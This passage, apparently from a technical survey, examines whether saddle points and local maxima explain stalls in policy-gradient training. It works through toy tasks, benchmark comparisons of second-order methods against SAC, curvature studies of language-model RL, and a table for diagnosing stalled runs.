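An algorithm can check this in polynomial time by finding the subspace of zero curvature and restricting the array of third derivatives to it. The condition fails exactly when some entry of the restricted array is nonzero. At the uniform policy of the three-choice parity task, the zero-curvature subspace is the whole parameter space and the third derivative with respect to a, b and c is 1/16, so the test correctly rejects the policy.

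The test accepts the uniform policy in the four-choice version, where the first nonzero derivative is of fourth order. It can also miss an increase along a curve. For example, J = −y² − x²y has a third-order stationary point at the origin. On any straight line through the origin, no nearby point has a higher value, but on the curve y = −x²/2, J equals x⁴/4, which is positive for every x ≠ 0.

Anandkumar and Ge find points that meet the third-order condition by alternating cubic-regularised steps with third-order steps. A third-order step looks for a subspace where the third derivatives are large compared with the curvature, then tries random directions in it until one has a large enough third derivative. Searching only directions of exactly zero curvature would not be enough, because the curvature can be slightly unfavourable at every point on the way to a non-strict saddle. If the set of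 points with values at least as good as the starting value is bounded, every limit point of the algorithm meets the condition.

The method would need a lot of computation and memory for a neural network policy. A full array of third derivatives for a million parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, and the guaranteed gain from a third-order step is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the number of parameters, if the other constants stay the same. The approach also can't be extended efficiently to higher orders in general, because Anandkumar and Ge proved that finding a fourth-order local optimum is NP-hard even for smooth functions with bounded derivatives.

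### A local maximum can be a poor policy

Even a perfect test for local optimality would accept poor local maxima, such as the lower peak in the aiming task. The lopsided matching task shows how hard they can be to leave. Suppose that agreement on option 1 still earns 1 but agreement on option 2 now earns 0.5. With p and q again the probabilities of option 1, the expected return is

J = pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q) = ⅓ + (3/2)(p − ⅓)(q − ⅓)

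The only stationary point at finite parameters is p = q = ⅓, where J = ⅓. It is a strict saddle with eigenvalues of ±2/27 in the logistic parameters. Gradient ascent increases both probabilities if they both start above ⅓, so that J tends to 1, and reduces both if they both start below ⅓, so that J tends to 0.5. For example, from p = q = 0.25, J rises from 0.344 towards 0.5, which is half the highest possible return.

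The policy p = q = 0 is a local maximum in terms of the probabilities, although a logistic policy can only approach it. The factored formula shows that J exceeds ⅓ only when p and q are on the same side of ⅓, so any continuous path from the poor policy to the good one must pass through a return of ⅓ or less. Small improvements therefore cannot take an agent from a return close to 0.5 to the good policy, because its return would first have to fall by about a third.

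Several random starts would solve this particular task. If p and q are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both exceed ⅓ with probability 4/9. With ten starts, the chance that at least one run tends to the best policy is therefore more than 99.7%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that local optima usually perform reasonably well, whereas saddle points can stall training. The two-choice task partly supports this view, because the worse a local maximum is, the fewer starting points lead to it. If agreement on option 2 earns 0.01 instead of 0.5, the threshold falls from ⅓ to about 0.0099.

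This protection disappears with more choices. Suppose the agent makes ten blind choices and receives a return of 1 if all are option 1, 0.01 if all are option 2, and 0 otherwise. If each choice is option 1 with the same probability p, gradient ascent moves towards all option 2 whenever p starts below 0.375. An agent that starts at p = 0.3 ends with 1% of the best possible return.

Zheng and Tang give an example of a local optimum at finite parameters, in a two-dimensional LQG problem where the controller has only one memory variable. The cost has two local minima, of about 7.44 and 17.97. The controllers that keep the system stable form separate regions, and the cost grows without limit at their edges, so gradient descent with small steps cannot cross between them. The worse controller meets every local condition for a minimum among controllers with one memory variable. Adding a second, unconnected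 memory variable leaves its cost unchanged but turns it into a strict saddle for almost every choice of the new variable's decay rate.

### When a second-order guarantee is worth having

The argument for second-order guarantees is strongest where theory rules out poor local optima. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) describes convergence to global optima from all starting points except a set of zero volume when every stationary point is either a global optimum or a strict saddle. Full-order LQG control comes close to this case, because resetting the unused memory turns its suboptimal stationary points into strict saddles.

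Elsewhere, a small enough ε still excludes steep saddles, and the best known exponent for a second-order guarantee is no worse than for a first-order one. A practitioner who has the resources to estimate curvature therefore has little reason to prefer the weaker, first-order guarantee.

Non-strict saddles may be rare, since a slight change in the rewards can remove them, but a strict saddle can also pass an approximate second-order test if its upward curvature is small enough. Adding a bonus of 0.01 to the three-choice parity task when the first two choices agree gives the uniform policy an upward curvature of 0.00125. This makes the saddle strict, so an exact test would reject the policy. But with ρ = ¼ and ε = 0.00001, the curvature tolerance is about 0.0016, so the policy still passes the approximate test.

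Neural networks also have degenerate stationary points that arise from their structure. Anandkumar and Ge mention units with zero weights and pairs of units with identical weights, both of which are common when a network has more units than it needs. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and the unit outputs zero for a zero input, changing only its incoming or only its outgoing weights does not change the policy. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero whatever the rewards are, as it is for unused memory in an LQG controller. Anandkumar and Ge cite several studies in which such points, and the plateaus around them, slowed learning substantially.

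## What do experiments show about saddle points in policy training?

On several standard tasks, methods designed to escape saddle points have achieved higher returns than earlier policy gradient methods. It is much less clear that saddle points explain the difference, because the papers compare returns and do not report the gradient and curvature at the points where the saddle-escaping runs ended.

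### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, with 30 runs per method. REINFORCE and their random-horizon method with ordinary steps reached almost the same return, and the version with periodically enlarged steps beat both. Zhang and colleagues then added 10 to every reward. This leaves the best policies unchanged in a task that never ends early, but it gives the rewards mixed signs, so the escape proof no longer applies. Returns fell and varied more between runs. They suggest that different runs may have ended at different saddles or other stationary points.

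*Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* compares VR-SCP with six other methods on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each method's score reflects both performance and reliability. At each point in training, the researchers took the lower end of a confidence interval for the average return over several runs, then averaged these values over the whole of training. They used five runs to score each candidate setting of a method and ten for the final result.

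| Method | Guarantee | Reacher | Walker | Humanoid | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VR-SCP | second-order | −10.9 | 486 | 484 | 891 |
| VR-BGPO | first-order | −15.2 | 321 | 410 | 862 |
| PAGE-PG | first-order | −17.4 | 248 | 357 | 339 |
| ACR-PN | second-order | −17.2 | 201 | 260 | 74 |
| IS-MBPG | first-order | −21.8 | 204 | 201 | 312 |
| HAPG | first-order | −19.5 | 104 | 161 | 75 |
| REINFORCE | first-order | −20.1 | 80 | 156 | 264 |

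Khorasani and colleagues attribute the result on Walker to VR-SCP escaping saddle points or local maxima that trapped the other methods. But a second-order guarantee does not cover escape from local maxima, so if the other methods had stopped at one, VR-SCP's success would need another explanation.

Sun and colleagues tested an eight-parameter policy on CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With up to 50,000 samples, VR-CR-PN's return was 0.25 to 0.5 higher than that of CR-PN, the same kind of method without variance reduction, and its results varied less. Each balanced step gives a reward of 1, so without discounting, the gain would be at most half a step. With γ = 0.9, a rise from 9 to 9.5 would mean balancing for about 28 steps instead of 22. Both methods have second-order guarantees, so the experiment tests variance reduction and cannot show a benefit from escaping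 saddles.

### Other explanations for the higher returns

Methods with second-order guarantees do not consistently score higher on the MuJoCo tasks. ACR-PN has such a guarantee, yet it scores below first-order VR-BGPO on all four tasks and comes last on Hopper. On Walker, VR-SCP, the other second-order method, scores 166 points above VR-BGPO, the best first-order method, but 285 above ACR-PN. The gap between the two second-order methods is therefore larger than VR-SCP's lead over the best first-order method.

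Faster learning could explain part of the difference. Suppose two methods both end at a return of 500 with no variation between runs. One that climbs steadily from zero during the first fifth of training and then stays at 500 scores 450, while one that climbs steadily from zero throughout training scores 250. This gap of 200 is larger than VR-SCP's lead over VR-BGPO on Walker, even though the two hypothetical methods end with equally good policies.

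Step length could also explain the result, especially in the pendulum experiment. If every tenth step were ten times as long as the others, the average step would be 1.9 times as long as a regular one. Longer steps can speed up learning on an ordinary slope, and Zhang and colleagues do not describe a control run with the same average step size.

Their reward test has a similar problem. It adds 10 to the reward at each step, which raises the reward from −0.5 to 9.5 for a pendulum at rest upright and from −10.4 to −0.4 for one hanging straight down. Without a baseline, the noise in a gradient estimate grows with the size of the rewards, so the change makes the noise about 19 times as large near a good policy and shrinks it to a small fraction near a bad one. The weaker noise near bad policies fits the theory that runs need noise to escape saddle points. But the stronger noise near good policies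 could also lower returns and make them more variable, even if there were no saddle point.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the enlarged-step method with baselines. One outperformed the version without a baseline, and the other did worse, although all three have the same second-order guarantee. The choice of gradient estimator therefore affects returns in a way the guarantee does not capture.

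Chen (2026), in *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reran VR-SCP on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs of 300,000 steps each. The paper compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that learns from stored past experience and has no second-order guarantee. VR-SCP ended with a lower return than SAC on all six tasks. Its return was 206 on Walker2d, against 2,220 for SAC, and 122 on Humanoid, against 783.

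This is not a fair test of saddle escape. SAC can reuse each step of experience many times, whereas VR-SCP needs fresh trajectories, and 300,000 steps amount to only 600 trajectories of 500 steps. Chen also used the settings from the released code without tuning them for the newer versions of the tasks. Still, the result shows that a good exponent in ε is a poor guide to performance over a practical number of steps.

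The settings that Chen lists from that code include a "KL limit" of 0.01 on Walker2d and 0.1 elsewhere. KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities change, so this is presumably a cap on the size of each policy update. The published VR-SCP algorithm has no such cap. If the original experiments also used the cap, it may explain some of VR-SCP's stability.

### A more controlled comparison

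Chen's main experiment changes only the gradient that updates the policy, keeping SAC's critic, stored data and policy objective. One variant adapts saddle-free Newton, which divides each gradient component by the absolute value of the curvature, so its steps, unlike plain Newton steps, point away from a saddle along directions of upward curvature. Chen's own method, EQUIP, tries to balance the upward and downward curvature. Both methods estimate curvature in a subspace of at most 32 dimensions, built from recent gradients.

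| Task | SAC | With saddle-free Newton | With EQUIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,220 | 2,923 | 3,192 |
| Humanoid | 783 | 1,004 | 1,312 |
| Ant | 1,858 | 1,910 | 2,233 |
| Pusher | −25.8 | −28.1 | −25.4 |

Curvature information seems to help on some of these tasks, but two further tests cast doubt on saddle escape as the explanation. EQUIP rescales its adjusted gradient so that the predicted first-order improvement matches that of the original gradient. Without this rescaling, its average return over training on Walker2d fell from 1,538 to 1,044, below the 1,152 of plain SAC, so step length evidently matters a great deal.

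In the other test, Chen averaged the curvature estimate over four batches of data instead of one. The average return over training fell on five of the six tasks, including a drop of 585 on HalfCheetah, even though a less noisy estimate should help a method that depends on finding the right escape direction. The noise may have been useful, or the adjustment may work for reasons that have little to do with accurate curvature.

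### The missing measurements

Direct evidence that a run escaped a saddle would be a near-zero gradient and clear upward curvature where the first-order method stopped, followed by an increase in return along that upward direction. The return alone cannot show that the run escaped a saddle.

Zhang and colleagues plot the squared gradient norm for their method with ordinary steps, but not for the version with enlarged steps. With a constant step size, the norm levels off above zero, as the theory predicts, so some of those runs did not reach a stationary point. Khorasani and colleagues report neither gradient norms nor Hessian eigenvalues. Sun and colleagues say that computing them precisely is intractable and compare estimated returns instead.

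Curvature can't be computed exactly when an agent learns from samples, but it could have been usefully estimated in these experiments. The pendulum network has 161 weights and biases, so its full Hessian has fewer than 26,000 entries. The CartPole policy has eight parameters, but its action probabilities depend only on the four differences between the parameters for "left" and "right", so ten distinct second derivatives describe all the curvature. VR-CR-PN already estimates the Hessian at every update, so recording the estimate's largest eigenvalue would have taken almost no extra computation. VR-SCP can multiply its Hessian estimate by any vector, which is all that standard eigenvalue methods require.

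### Direct studies of the surface

Another line of work examines the objective without testing an escape method. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, probed it with pairs of opposite random moves and found that more random policies can make it smoother in some tasks. The sum of the two changes in return estimates the curvature along the move, because the slope cancels:

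J(θ + δ) + J(θ − δ) − 2J(θ) ≈ δᵀHδ

Random moves can easily miss a saddle in a large network. Suppose a policy has 10,000 parameters and, at a stationary point, the return has a curvature of 0.125 in one direction and −0.125 in every direction orthogonal to it. The average curvature along a random direction is −0.12498, compared with −0.125 at a maximum that curves downward equally in all directions. Practically every random move lowers the return, so the saddle looks like a local maximum.

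In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient estimates from ordinary batch sizes often agree poorly with the true gradient. They also found that the surrogate objective, which methods such as PPO maximise in place of J, can have a different shape from the true return. Sullivan and colleagues plotted reward surfaces in *Cliff Diving* (2022) and found cliffs, where a short move along the policy gradient makes the return collapse. By Chen's account, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found that the gradients of PPO and SAC often lie mostly in a small subspace of high curvature, which can stay similar over several updates. A training run can therefore stall for several reasons other than a saddle point.

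*Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks Hessian eigenvalues while PPO trains a policy for video streaming. Restated for maximisation, its results show that the objective curved strongly downward in a few directions and slightly upward in at least one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) finds curvature of both signs in the final layer of language models trained on human preferences, and describes this as characteristic of saddle points.

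Mixed curvature can occur where the gradient is nonzero, so it is not enough to identify a saddle point. In the two-step task with J = pq and a logistic parameter for each choice, the Hessian at p = q = ½ has eigenvalues of 1/16 and −1/16. Both partial derivatives are 1/8 there, and the task has no stationary points.

Many of these measurements also concern the wrong function. PPO's surrogate objective holds the estimated advantages fixed, and SAC's policy objective holds the critic fixed, so neither accounts for how the value of one action changes when the policy changes elsewhere. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimates curvature for language models with a formula that also has no terms linking different steps. Like the approximation that treats Q as constant, such measurements would miss all the curvature at the matching-task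 saddle.

Curvature estimates become noisier as a policy becomes more certain. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers policies whose actions have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It proves that, under certain conditions, the expected size of the curvature estimate from a single state and action grows like 1/σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by about 100. The curvature of J itself need not grow like this. At the low peak of the aiming task, it changes only from about −0.35 at σ = 1 to about −1 as σ tends to zero, because the individual estimates become very large but mostly cancel when averaged.

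### Language models

Measuring curvature in a large language model is possible but takes a lot of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) says that measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue directly takes too much computation, and uses a less demanding substitute on models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) cites an earlier tool that estimated the distribution of eigenvalues for models with 10 to 70 billion parameters.

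Neither kind of measurement is designed to find a direction that escapes a saddle point. The largest eigenvalue of a loss is the strongest downward curvature of the corresponding objective, which matters for choosing a stable step size. An escape direction has a negative eigenvalue, at the other end of the spectrum. The overall distribution of eigenvalues can also miss it, since one negative eigenvalue among billions is enough to make a saddle strict. The 7-billion-parameter measurements cover stages of training before any reinforcement learning.

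*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, 2026) connects local curvature to the variation in rewards for the same prompt and confirms the connection on two sets of mathematics problems. The result helps explain why GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It concerns step size and does not show what kind of point training reaches.

The paths that weights take during training offer indirect evidence about saddle points. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to each weight's path. The fits explain about 80% of the variation for a typical weight, compared with about 40% under supervised training, and the pattern recurs across 13 settings. A run that approaches a saddle and then leaves usually turns, as in the matching-task run from a = 2, b = −1.999, where a falls almost to 0 and then rises above 3. Nearly straight paths make such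 turns less likely in these runs, but they are compatible with slow progress across a plateau.

### Stalls in a landscape without traps

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, studied tasks where they could check whether a stalled run is "trapped in a local optimum", as engineers often describe it. In one task, parity, the policy reads a string of random bits one at a time, writes a bit after each, and earns a reward of 1 if its final bit correctly indicates whether the number of ones was odd. At each position, the policy sees only the current input bit and the bit it wrote just before, and it has a separate table entry for each combination of the two.

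Rubin and Ringel derive a formula for this task that can be used to count the policies. For five bits, there are 262,144 deterministic policies. Sixteen are perfect, and about 92% have a return of exactly ½ because at some step they lose information that they need later.

However, Rubin and Ringel prove that changing one table entry at a time can lead from any deterministic policy to a perfect one without ever lowering the return. A random search that accepts every change that does not lower the return reliably found perfect policies. On the same family of tasks, exact policy updates without sampling noise often stopped far short of perfect policies. The updates had no signal to move between policies with equal returns, whereas the random search kept moving among them until it found an improvement.

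The second-order test can also be misleading in these flat regions. If a policy loses the necessary information at three separate steps, changing any two table entries still leaves at least one such step, so the return stays at ½. The gradient and Hessian with respect to the action probabilities are therefore both zero, and the policy passes both exact tests even though a path to a perfect policy exists.

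Random resets and strong entropy bonuses often got these runs moving again. In small transformers trained on related tasks, entropy bonuses with a weight of up to 0.1 left every run at chance on strings of length eight. With a weight of 0.3, five of eight runs exceeded 95% accuracy on one task and three of eight on another. (This weight is 10 to 100 times the usual one and would probably damage a pretrained model.)

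Other versions of the task do have traps. When the table used the same entries at every position, small barriers blocked most runs. When neighbouring inputs tended to be equal, large barriers appeared in about 12% of runs. A flat training curve looks much the same in all these cases.

### Diagnosing a stalled run

Several measurements, taken at the saved parameters of a stalled run, can separate the main possibilities.

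| Cause of the stall | Gradient of J | Largest curvature λmax | What can restart progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or overlong steps | not small | any | larger batches or shorter steps |
| Strict saddle | near zero | clearly positive | a small move along the top eigenvector |
| Plateau | tiny but nonzero | tiny | rescaled gradients, easier tasks or demonstrations |
| Non-strict saddle or flat region | near zero | near zero | changing several parameters together |
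| Local maximum | near zero | zero or negative | only a large change, or a new start |

The first step is to estimate the gradient, but noise makes its length easy to overestimate. In the single decision between rewards of 11 and 10, the squared length of an estimate from one run averages 27.6 at θ = 0, while the true squared slope is 0.0625. The dot product of unbiased gradient estimates from two independent batches avoids this overestimate. It averages exactly ‖∇J‖² because the errors in the two estimates are independent.

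The largest eigenvalue has a similar bias. If the true Hessian of a 100-parameter policy is zero and each entry of the estimate has an independent error of about 0.01, the largest estimated eigenvalue will be about 0.2. It is safer to find the top eigenvector with one set of trajectories and measure the curvature along it with another. The estimate must also include the terms that link different steps.

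A direct test is then to move the policy in both directions along that eigenvector and measure the return. At the matching-task saddle, a move of length 1 raises J from 0.5 to 0.558. This difference is twice its standard error after roughly 600 runs at each point.

Dividing the gradient by the return helps to identify a plateau close to the lowest possible return. If rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio ∇J/J is the average of ∇log pθ(τ) over successful runs only. This ratio is zero at the coin-tossing saddle, but its length is almost exactly 1 in the one-choice task at θ = −10 and about 3.4 in the 20-choice task with p = ¼, even though the gradients in both tasks are tiny. The test needs at least a few successful runs, which may take tens of thousands of attempts or more. It can also miss a plateau where lucky guesses keep the return up, as in the flat region that Huang and colleagues analysed.

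A further check is to restart three copies of training from the same saved point. One continues unchanged, one first takes a small step along the top eigenvector, and one first takes a random step of the same length. At a strict saddle with a curvature of 1/8 and a step size of 1, a displacement of 0.1 along the eigenvector grows to 1 in about 20 updates. After a random step of the same length in 10,000 dimensions, reaching that displacement along the eigenvector takes about 59 updates. At an isolated local maximum, both displaced copies return to where they started, and on a plateau neither small step makes much difference. A fourth copy with a larger step size would show whether longer steps alone explain the improvement, which the published comparisons do not establish.
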